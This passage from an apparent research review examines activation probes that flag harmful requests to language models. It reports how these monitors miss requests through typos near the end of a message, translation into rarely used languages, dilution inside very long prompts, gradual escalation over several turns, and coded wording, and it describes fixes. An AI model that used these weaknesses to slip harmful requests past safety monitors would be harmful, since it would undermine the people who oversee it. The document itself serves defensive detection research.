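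An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe scored the harmless prompt higher than the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs. A probe with no useful signal would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so this one still picked up a difference between the two groups, but it ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The ranking could have flipped if, for example, removing the words made the harmful prompts blander than the harmless ones. The result shows that the probe's scores depended on those words, but it doesn't rule out that meaning also played a part.

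Deleting words also tends to remove the harm. The request "How do I build a bomb?" is no longer harmful without the word "bomb", so a good detector should lower its score. Swapping one name for another with the same meaning, as Kim and Kang did with "COVID-19", avoids this problem because the right answer stays the same.

Another way to make word counts useless is to select prompts instead of editing them. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts from one collection. In each round, the researchers trained a word-frequency classifier to separate them from harmless prompts and kept only the half it separated least well. After further checks, 13,527 prompts remained that this kind of classifier could not distinguish from the harmless ones. Selection leaves every prompt intact, but it probably concentrates labelling errors, because harmless prompts mislabelled as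 harmful are hard to separate from other harmless prompts. The researchers used language models to check whether the requests were feasible, but kept the original labels for whether they were harmful.

*The Illusion of Intent* also proposes a remedy, contrastive training, in which the probe learns from matched pairs that share vocabulary. In a pilot study, this made probes substantially more robust on such pairs. A larger study of matched pairs better shows what this kind of training can achieve.

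### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on 450 matched pairs of requests. One request in a pair might ask for help deploying a piece of malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The main results come from 70 pairs that Schwarz first reviewed without seeing the experimental results or knowing which request was supposed to be harmful.

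The main probes are about as simple as a probe can be. Let z(x) be the list of numbers obtained by taking the highest value of each activation over all the tokens of a request x. Let μ₁ be the average of z over 100 AdvBench prompts and μ₀ the average over 100 Alpaca prompts. The score measures how far z(x) lies in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one:

s(x) = v · z(x), where v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

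Schwarz set each threshold so that about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts scored above it, then kept everything fixed. Before testing the probes on the pairs, Schwarz tested them on more AdvBench prompts and on XSTest, which Wang and colleagues also used and which contains harmless questions with alarming words.

| Model | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
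|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

The probe for Llama flagged 139 of the 140 requests in the pairs. It had learned to detect the topic, or something close to it, and both requests in each pair were on a dangerous topic.

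Yet the harmful request usually scored higher than its own partner, so the probes did pick up some of the difference between them. But scores also vary by topic. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 7, and those about card fraud score 6 and 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 5 blocks the harmless malware request, and a threshold of 8 lets the harmful card fraud request through. AUROC is 0.75 here, because one of the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request (6 against 7) comes out wrong.

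Schwarz's thresholds were bound to favour recall, but choosing new ones didn't solve the problem. When Schwarz set them using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schwarz also trained three more flexible types of classifier on the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations. These caught at least 92% of new AdvBench prompts, but only 20–67% of the harmful requests in the pairs. They blocked 0–21% of the harmless ones. So the same training data can produce a probe that blocks nearly everyone who asks about a dangerous topic, or one that misses many harmful requests. Some of these classifiers did better when Schwarz used the pairs to choose new thresholds, so the original thresholds caused some of the errors.

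### What XSTest can and cannot reveal

These problems did not show up on XSTest. The main probes flagged at most 1.2% of its questions, and the other three types of classifier flagged none. Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged 40–80% of the same questions, so that rate is not a general property of probes. The two studies extracted activations and trained probes differently, and Wang and colleagues don't specify which collections they trained on for this test. If their harmful examples were questions, their probes may have flagged XSTest items partly because most of those are questions too.

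A low flag rate on XSTest also doesn't show that a probe responds to meaning. Schwarz trained two word-frequency classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, one using words and the other using short strings of characters. They flagged only 4.8% and 0.8% of XSTest, respectively. Any detector that has learned to associate harm with AdvBench's way of phrasing instructions would leave most XSTest questions unflagged, whatever words they contain. Llorente-Saguer's probes may also have relied on phrasing, since they separated harmful prompts from XSTest slightly better than from Alpaca, although Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to be the harder test.

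XSTest's harmless prompts measure only false alarms, so a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score on them. They are useful for catching overcautious detectors, but a good score needs to be reported with recall at the same threshold.

The word-frequency classifiers also help show that the probes do more than count words. On the easier test, which used AdvBench and XSTest, these classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, close to the probes' 0.996–0.999. On the matched pairs, they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely above chance, while the main probes stayed between 0.701 and 0.860. The activations therefore gave the probes useful information that word counts from the same training prompts did not, though too little for a workable threshold.

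### What training on matched pairs restores

Schwarz next trained probes on the matched pairs themselves and tested them only on pairs left out of training. For the three models in this experiment, AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995, and the average of the two error rates fell to 4–11%. On two other sets of pairs, the same probes still reached an AUROC of 0.930–0.982. The activations therefore contain enough information for a simple classifier, trained on the right examples, to tell the harmful requests from their partners.

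But that information might still be about wording. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, with an average error of 12%. The requests in each pair share a topic but not all their words, and requests for legitimate work may more often contain verbs like "analyse" or mention authorisation. A scammer can learn to include such words. The probes did only slightly better than the word-frequency classifier, and part of that gap may come from subtler regularities in how a language model writes harmful and harmless requests.

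However, people use different words because they mean different things. "Deploy" and "analyse" are good evidence of what someone wants, and a detector that ignored them would be worse. Because word counts also succeed on these pairs, the pairs can't show whether a probe responds to meaning or to wording. Pairs made from the same words could. "How do I keep my ex from tracking my phone?" and "How do I keep tracking my ex from my phone?" contain the same words, so a classifier that counts single words must give them the same score. A probe that reliably told hundreds of such pairs apart would have to use more than vocabulary.

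### How far to trust the matched-pair study

Schwarz set the criteria for support before running the main test, so the result is less likely to come from choosing a convenient measure. Three of the five models met all the criteria, while the two Qwen models gave mixed results. On the other three sets of pairs, the main probes were again much worse at ranking requests than on the broad test. They caught 84–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 47–100% of the harmless ones.

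The pairs are the study's weakest point. Schwarz, the only author, assigned all the final labels, and no second person checked them. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels, and leaving out the disputed pairs changed AUROC by at most 0.023, so labelling errors probably don't explain the main result. But the judge rated the two requests as similar in form in only 72% of pairs. A classifier trained on the pairs can use differences in form as a shortcut, which makes the recovery to 0.98 less impressive.

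The requests are also synthetic, in English, and without any earlier conversation. The block rate of 69–99% on the harmless request in each pair applies to people such as security analysts and fraud investigators, since nearly all of their requests would resemble those. It doesn't measure how often a probe would block ordinary customers, few of whom ask about malware. The models are fairly old and have at most 32 billion parameters. Other people had modified two of them to stop refusing requests, but the results for those two don't differ systematically from the rest.

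Schwarz labelled each request by what it asks for, not by who sent it, so even a system whose probe scored perfectly on the pairs would need other safeguards, such as verified accounts, against false claims of authorisation.

### Better training data helps, but not evenly

Probes are usually trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, which differ in topic, phrasing and punctuation as well as in harmfulness, so a probe can separate them without learning what harmfulness is. More varied data should make this harder, and Fomin's experiments suggest that it does. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 collections totalling about 105,000 texts, then trained probes on all but one collection and tested them on the one left out.

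On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench this way. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model, each trained on one harmful collection, had caught 42% and 15%. On HarmBench, the probe caught 43%, while theirs had caught 29% and 8%. Variety clearly helped, though the probe still missed more than half of HarmBench. Overall AUROC was 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same collections, and 0.912 when the test collection was new. For the smallest of the four models, it fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

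Fomin also trained classifiers to identify which collection a text came from, and the best was right 96.6% of the time. A probe could use the source as a shortcut, because 11 of the collections are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. This shortcut can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on new collections, since the drop was larger for collections that contain both harmful and harmless texts. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source, accuracy on new collections fell by a further 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The features that identify a collection therefore seem to overlap with those that indicate harm. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap in accuracy between familiar and new collections.

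Carefully chosen training examples may help more than variety alone. Schwarz trained another group of probes on about 3,000 hand-reviewed requests in 43 categories, 24 harmful and 19 harmless. The training data included none of the matched pairs, and the probes' thresholds were set using other requests from the same collection. On the 70 main pairs, the probes caught 87–97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13–26% of the harmless ones, far fewer than the 69–99% blocked in the first experiment. On the other sets of pairs, they caught only 56–91% of the harmful requests but blocked 5–14% of the harmless ones. Schwarz also changed how the probes combined tokens and adjusted for variation in the activations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

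### A failed probe is one way of using the activations

Two probes on the same layer of the same model can measure different things. Llorente-Saguer compared a probe that takes the highest activations over a prompt's tokens with one that uses the last token after adding the model's chat formatting. Both reached an AUROC of about 0.99, but their directions were about 73 degrees apart. Removing the last-token direction from the activations cut that probe's AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40, even after retraining. Probes that used the highest activations lost almost nothing, so neither direction is the model's only representation of harm.

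A probe's results also depend on which token it reads. In Fomin's study, a probe on the last token of the user's message caught 43% of HarmBench, and one on the last token before the chatbot's answer caught 65%. On another collection, switching to the later token reduced the figure from 71% to 29%. Wang and colleagues tried several layers and classifiers but only the last token, so their results cover a small part of what a probe could do.

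The way a probe combines its token scores may also cause false alarms. If it takes the highest score, a single alarming word can trigger a flag regardless of the other words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that false alarms caused by keywords persisted even with plenty of harmless training text from the same scientific field, and attributes this partly to how probes combine scores. More data alone may therefore not be enough to fix such probes. The paper's alternative looks for evidence across a stretch of text.

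### What the model itself distinguishes

The evidence is least certain about what the activations encode, whether or not a particular probe uses it. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that harmful prompts and their cleaned versions clustered together. They inferred that the representations mainly reflect structure. But such a plot shows only the directions in which prompts vary most, and harm may be encoded in another. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harm direction was about 82 degrees from the direction of greatest variation among harmless prompts, so a plot of that variation would show almost none of the harm direction.

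Llorente-Saguer also found that probes worked almost equally well on models that other people had modified to stop refusing, so the probes are not just detecting the model preparing to refuse. They could still be detecting mostly vocabulary, which the modification does not change. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, and found that the 55 directions have much in common. Pushing the activations along the main shared direction nearly eliminated harmful output and reduced the model's usefulness only slightly. This shows that the direction affects what the model does, but not that every wording of a harmful request activates it.

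Wang and colleagues took the most direct approach and asked three of their models whether each prompt was harmful. The answers were right for 96.5–100% of the prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. A model computes its answer from its activations, so they must contain the necessary information by the time it answers. This strongly suggests that the probes' misses on AdvBench and HarmBench did not happen because the models failed to understand the prompts. But the researchers don't report the models' answers for the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where vocabulary and templates are misleading.

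Schwarz's study comes closer to that test. Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose the harmful request in each of 151 matched pairs, and it chose correctly in both orders for 144 of them. On the same pairs, the probe's AUROC was 0.824. Choosing between two requests is easier than judging one alone, so these results don't show that only the model can tell the requests apart. The probe also did well at the easier task, putting 65 of 70 pairs in the right order on the main set. A fair comparison would have the model judge each of the 302 requests separately, at the same false-positive rate as the probe.

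## Do probes still work when spelling, language or length changes?

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, language models recognised harmful requests that probes on the same models often missed. Misspellings, translations and long documents are useful for studying this gap because they can greatly change a request's form without changing its meaning. Researchers can check separately whether the model still understands the request. If it does and the probe fails, the problem is probably how the probe uses the model's activations.

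### Three typing errors and a 12-point loss

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested a probe on text with ordinary typing errors. All three work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They trained the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at a single token, the marker that ends the user's message, using 168,440 texts from 29 collections. About a third of the texts were malicious, including harmful requests, scams and attempts to override a model's instructions.

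The researchers then applied up to five small edits to each test text. They put a neighbouring-key typo in the last word and another earlier on, wrongly capitalised a letter, changed a final question mark to a full stop, and added or removed a final full stop. Not every edit fitted every text, and the edits changed an average of 3.3 characters. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, the company's summary of the study, gives "reset my accpunt now" as an example.

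When the texts were misspelled, the probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious texts. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, because most of the newly missed texts still scored higher than the great majority of harmless ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, the probe caught 96.7% of the misspelled malicious texts. The researchers had already reset the threshold for the misspelled texts, so resetting it can't recover the lost recall at the same false-positive rate.

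The same light misspellings rarely changed how the models understood a request. A judge model compared the answers that Llama and two other models gave to clean and misspelled versions of 100 prompts, and found that they reflected the same understanding in 96–100% of cases.

### Why errors near the end matter most

A language model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so a typo affects the activations at the misspelled word and at every later token. David and colleagues measured this effect as the angle between the activations with and without the typo. The angle averaged 43–56 degrees at the misspelled token across three models, and fell to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

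At the end-of-message marker, which is identical in every prompt, the activations for unrelated prompts differ by 34.6 degrees. A typo ten tokens before the marker shifts the activations there by 4.7 degrees, and replacing the question mark right before the marker with a full stop shifts them by 7.9 degrees. Zenity Labs concludes that one typo moves the activations further than a change of subject, but its comparison is misleading because it uses the larger initial angle, which was measured at a word the typo had changed.

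The test is therefore close to a worst case for this kind of probe, since most of the edits fall at the very end of the message. David and colleagues don't claim that the combination matches what users type. Most typos in a long message will be far enough from the end to have little effect, but in a short message they may not be. For example, changing "France" to "Crance" in a question about the country's capital shifted the activations at the marker by 44 degrees.

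When the researchers instead misspelled every second word, the probe lost 6.9 points of recall, less than it lost from about three edits near the end. This supports the distance explanation, but punctuation could also explain the difference, because the second test left it unchanged. Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation almost perfectly separates AdvBench from Alpaca, and this probe was trained on both datasets. It may have learned to rely on a final full stop, which the first set of edits then removed or faked. Running the typos and the punctuation edits separately on the original probe would show how much each contributes.

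### Pooling, training on errors, and a short suffix

A more flexible classifier on the same token did no better, losing 12.5 points. Using more tokens helped a lot. The table shows the recall each design lost at a false-positive rate of 1%. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, has several learned scoring rules, called heads, and adds up each head's highest score for any token.

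| What the probe uses | Loss from edits near the end | Loss with every second word misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Plain average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Plain average of all tokens, each scored by a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 0.5 | 3.9 |

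All the pooled designs still work when errors are confined to one place, because the other tokens outweigh the damaged ones. When errors are spread throughout the text, a plain average includes all the damaged tokens, while the last two designs can give them little or no weight.

Developers who want to keep a last-token probe can train it on misspelled text. David and colleagues applied a random mix of edits to each training text, which raised recall on misspelled test texts from 85.4% to 93.8% without hurting performance on clean ones. This method needs few resources, but developers have to guess which errors users will make.

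Their third remedy relies on the shift fading quickly. After the user's message, the system adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens, an instruction to reflect carefully on the message, and the probe uses the activations at the end of the suffix. The system then discards the suffix so that it doesn't affect the chatbot's answer. Recall was 99.3% on clean texts and 98.7% on misspelled ones, and the extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a related result for chatbots' answers, where probes separated safe from unsafe text better at specially inserted tokens than at the last token the chatbot had written. However, that comparison used training accuracy, which is weak evidence of how well the probes would work on new data.

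The suffix worked this well only on text from familiar collections. The researchers also left one collection out of training at a time and tested the probe on it. For the seven collections with both malicious and harmless texts, the suffix raised average recall on clean text from 38.9% to 47.2%. But it did not make the probe less sensitive to typing errors, which lowered recall by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 points without it. Missed detections on clean text were a much bigger problem than typing errors, since the probe missed more than half of the malicious texts even with the suffix.

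### Translation into well-known languages

Some probes perform almost as well on translated text, even though translation replaces nearly every token. Wiryadi (2026) tested probes that Alex McKenzie and colleagues had designed in 2025 to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad outcome could do serious harm. The probes' training data contained no Indonesian, but when Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian, average AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. Performance had dropped much more, by 6–13%, between the synthetic training data and more natural conversations.

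This was a five-week project on one language. The typing study also shows that recall can fall sharply even when AUROC falls only slightly. Larger studies support the result for widely used languages, but their findings conflict for languages that models handle poorly.

### Languages the model knows poorly

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. Six of the languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in these six.

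The researchers then built a simple probe from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten widely used languages. It separated the two groups in all six rarer languages, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85. The models' activations therefore differed between harmful and harmless prompts even where the models rarely refused.

But scores were lower overall in the rarer languages, which matters for any detector with a fixed threshold. For example, if harmful prompts in English score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, a developer might set the threshold at 5. If every score is 4 points lower in Khmer, harmful prompts score about 4 and harmless ones about −2. The probe then misses the harmful prompts, even though its AUROC within Khmer is as high as in English.

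A few examples in the target language are often enough to correct this. Aziz and colleagues found that using only one or two harmful and harmless prompts in the language to choose a new threshold often improved results, and usually worked better than building a new probe from so few examples. They also used a version of the probe to strengthen refusals by pushing the model's activations in the harmful direction whenever the probe flagged a prompt. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, refusals of harmful prompts in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. They conclude that the models mostly represent harm in these languages but fail to act on it.

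Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that this conclusion depends on using harmless prompts that look nothing like harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy test, the probes separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless ones. The harder test used XSTest's harmless questions and the harmful questions written to resemble them. The table shows AUROC for some of the languages on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

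| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, look-alikes | Aya, easy | Aya, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The harder test suggests that a probe trained in English can barely tell a harmful Amharic question from a harmless one with similar wording, even though the easy column makes it look as if the probe works in Amharic. Schwarz's matched pairs showed a similar weakness in English, in probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Balani and Panda's probes, which were trained on XSTest itself, learned this finer distinction well in English but failed to carry it over to translations in the rarer languages.

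### Is the translation at fault, or the model?

Poor translation could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap, but AUROC on Qwen dropped by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese.

This check can miss some mistranslations, because many of XSTest's harmless questions depend on a double meaning, such as "killing" a Python process. If a translator chooses a word that can only mean killing a living thing, the question loses its harmless sense, but translating it back still produces "kill", so the overlap doesn't reveal the error. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), which covers Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, acknowledges that neither automatic scores nor its authors' own checks could guarantee that a translated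 prompt was as harmful or harmless as the original. Native speakers would need to check the XSTest translations before anyone could rely on the exact figures.

The harmful prompts also differ between the two tests, so the harmless ones may not explain the whole drop. The way models split text into tokens may also contribute. Qwen needs about eight tokens of Telugu for each English word, which might spread the meaning more thinly. But token count alone doesn't explain the differences between languages. AUROC fell by 0.07 in Hindi and 0.42 in Amharic, even though Qwen needs about five tokens per English word in both.

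The simplest explanation may be that the models don't understand these languages well enough. Aziz and colleagues gave their models a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the six rarer languages. Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies used, scored 26–28%, where random guessing would give 25%. If the model can hardly follow a question in Amharic, its activations may not contain the distinction the probe needs.

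However, the knowledge test may understate what models understand. Gemma scored only 29% in Swahili, but it refused 86% of harmful Swahili prompts and 1% of harmless ones, so it must have understood a good deal. Asking each model to judge the translated XSTest questions directly and comparing its answers with the probe's would be more informative.

### Requests inside very long prompts

A long prompt can contain a harmful request word for word, surrounded by other text. Kramár and colleagues placed short requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or among large amounts of code, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts.

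| Detector | Long attack prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention-weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
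| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The plain average fails because a 50-token request hardly changes the average over a 900,000-token prompt. Attention can give those tokens more weight, but its weights have to add up to one, so a huge number of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. Suppose a probe gives each of 50 suspicious tokens 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together, they receive 94% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt but less than 1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

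Taking the highest score avoids this dilution because harmless text can't lower a maximum, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports a similar trade-off without such long prompts. Taking the highest score over all tokens caught harmful requests that a last-token probe had missed, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt.

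The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single odd token has less influence and distant text can't dilute the score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* goes further with a probe that averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one alarming phrase isn't enough to trigger a flag. At a 1% false-positive rate, this probe's recall was about 36% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong earlier probes.

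Training on long prompts also works, but Kramár and colleagues found it 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The percentages for most detectors are consistent with a test set of 231 long attack prompts. If the test set was that size, the selected probe missed 7 and the automatically designed one missed 11, a difference too small to rank them. The plain average would have missed 229, so both probes clearly did better.

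The selected probe solved the length problem but still missed 26% of conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The plain average missed 63% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

### One layer or several

Developers also have to choose which layer to probe, since a model transforms its activations dozens of times between input and output. The best layer depends on how hard the distinction is. In Balani and Panda's study, the best layer for the easy English test was the 13th of 28 in Qwen and the 3rd of 32 in Aya. For the look-alikes, it was the 23rd in Qwen and the 20th in Aya. A developer who chose a layer using easy examples would probably pick one too early for the hard cases.

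A probe that uses every layer avoids the need to choose one. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared single-layer and multi-layer probes on nine models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its own probe measures how far a prompt lies on the harmful or harmless side of a boundary in each layer, then combines summaries of those distances. Average AUROC rose only from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.955, but recall at a false-positive rate of 3% rose from 56.4% to 64.3%. On collections left out of training, AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.898. Most of the benefit came from measuring how far, and in how many layers, a prompt lay on the harmful side, while measuring changes from one layer to the next added almost nothing.

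How a probe draws its boundaries can matter as much as the number of layers. On the three hardest collections left out of training, Sim and Park's full probe caught 29.1% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%. A simpler version, which only checks whether a prompt is closer to the average harmful or the average harmless prompt in each layer, caught 37.5%. Boundaries fitted closely to the training data separated that data far more sharply than the simple averages did, but they kept only 31% of their separation on the hard collections, while the averages kept 95%. This is probably because a close fit picks up more of the training collections' quirks.

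A probe's performance also depends on which part of each layer it uses. Probes usually take the running total to which all of a model's components add their results. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, probes for chemical weapons instead used the output of one type of component, the feed-forward networks. Their scores rose by 7–12 points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates.

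These studies give good reason to use several layers when the data are unfamiliar. But they didn't test misspelled versions of the same prompts, and the typing study used only one layer, so the results don't show whether extra layers would have prevented its 12-point loss.

### What a probe inherits from the model

A probe can detect a meaning only if the model itself decodes it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* demonstrates this with encoded text. The probe performed close to chance while the model couldn't decode the text. Once the model had learned to decode it, the same probe performed about as well as it did on plain text, without retraining.

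A probe often detects less than the model it reads from. When Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify long attack prompts, it missed only 6% of them, while a probe that used a plain average of the model's activations missed 99%. The comparison isn't perfect, because asking the model to look for an attack may change what it computes. But the redesigned probes missed only 3–5% without any such instruction, so the activations already contained most of the necessary information.

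In these studies, probes seem to need little or no adjustment for translation into a language the model handles well, at least by AUROC. Typing errors near the end, long surrounding text and lower scores in a rarer language can all make a probe fail even though the model still interprets the request correctly, or at least represents its harmfulness. Developers can largely fix these failures without changing the model, by using other tokens, pooling them differently or resetting the threshold. But these fixes won't help a probe distinguish look-alike questions in Amharic if the model can't distinguish them itself.

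That last case still matters. Although a model can't give much help with a request it doesn't understand, it may understand enough to answer and too little to recognise the harm. Qwen refused only 4.4% of the harmful Amharic prompts in Aziz and colleagues' study, but the study didn't measure whether the models' answers would have been useful.

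## Do detectors recognise slang, euphemism and coded language?

Coded language hides a meaning from outsiders or filters while insiders can still recover it. Knowing the language a request is written in is enough to understand one that has been misspelled or translated, but not one that is coded. In some online chats, for example, "9" means that a parent is watching. Nothing about the digit suggests parents, and an outsider couldn't work out the meaning from the message alone.

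Coded language is harder to test than paraphrase. Any fluent speaker can check whether two sentences mean the same thing, but only someone who knows the code can confirm that "9" means "my mum is reading this". Codes also change faster than ordinary names, because people have a reason to drop a code once outsiders learn it. "Motrin", by contrast, has meant ibuprofen for decades.

### How users replace banned words

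Instagram once blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. *#thyghgapp* (2016), a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, found that users switched to altered spellings of the banned tags, some with just one extra letter at the end. According to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), users later began to avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether. A filter that tolerates odd spellings could catch the extra letter, but no text detector can catch a post whose text is unrelated to the subject.

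Posts with the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider eating-disorder community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). The comparison doesn't support the claim in the university's headline that banning words "makes it worse", because the most committed users may have been the most likely to adopt the new spellings. But users' replacement of banned tags is well documented, so a recall figure for coded language goes out of date, probably fastest on platforms that block what they detect.

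### What a reader needs to recover the meaning

Coded expressions keep changing, but the ways of making them may change more slowly. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) classified coded expressions by how a reader gets from the visible form to the hidden meaning, regardless of the topic or the writer's motive. They drafted classes from earlier classifications and linguistic theory, tested them on 300 posts, and added classes for expressions that didn't fit. They stopped when another 300 posts required no new class. The final scheme has 11 classes, divided into 33 mechanisms.

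The table arranges the classes by what a reader needs to understand the coded language. Most of the examples come from the paper. The last two columns show the share of coded passages that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found in social media posts, first with a prompt that didn't describe the mechanisms and then with one that did.

| What the reader needs | Kind of code | Example | Found without descriptions | Found with descriptions |
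|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spelling | Altered letters | "dr*g" for "drug" | 75.0% | 89.5% |
| The spelling | New words built from old ones | "covidiot" | 30.9% | 52.9% |
| The sound | Similar-sounding words | "not see" for "Nazi" | 59.2% | 68.5% |
| A rule | Ciphers and word games | "ex-say" (Pig Latin) for "sex" | 26.8% | 44.9% |
| Shared knowledge | Ordinary signs with a new meaning | "9" for a watching parent | 39.7% | 56.7% |
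| Shared knowledge | Abbreviations | "DV" for domestic violence | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| Shared knowledge | Nicknames | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 59.4% | 90.6% |
| Shared knowledge | Another language or script | "muerte" for "death" | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| The context | Euphemism and vagueness | "passed away" for "died" | 51.1% | 58.5% |
| The context | Metaphor and association | "the bottle" for alcohol | 50.0% | 68.0% |
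| Any of these | Emoji and symbols | an arrow that means "read this word backwards" | 48.4% | 57.1% |

The sample has only 32 nicknames and 13 passages in another language or script, so those percentages are rough. The five needs also overlap. An emoji can stand for something it looks like or for a word that sounds like its name, and about 15% of the coded passages combine several classes. To decode "161", for example, a reader has to turn each digit into a letter of the alphabet to get AFA, and then know that AFA is short for "Anti-Fascist Action".

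Altered letters are the easiest kind to find, probably because most of the original word is still there. When an ordinary sign has a new meaning, its form gives no clue to the change, and GPT-5.4 missed 43% of these passages even with the descriptions. The figure for ciphers and word games is low partly because GPT-5.4 did not always mark the right passage. With descriptions, it flagged 95% of the posts that contained a cipher or word game, so it usually noticed that something in the post was coded.

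### Does describing the mechanisms help a language model?

Firoozfar and colleagues collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, nearly all from late 2025 and the spring of 2026. Two trained annotators independently marked every coded passage, agreed closely, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged whether a passage was coded before assigning it to a class, so a passage could count as coded without fitting the taxonomy. About 45% of the posts contained at least one coded passage.

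Three language models were then prompted to find codes in the same posts. Every prompt had the same instructions and four worked examples, and only the description of the mechanisms varied.

| Model | Mechanisms described? | Recall of coded passages | Precision on passages | Coded posts flagged | Other posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.48 | 0.79 | 60% | 7% |
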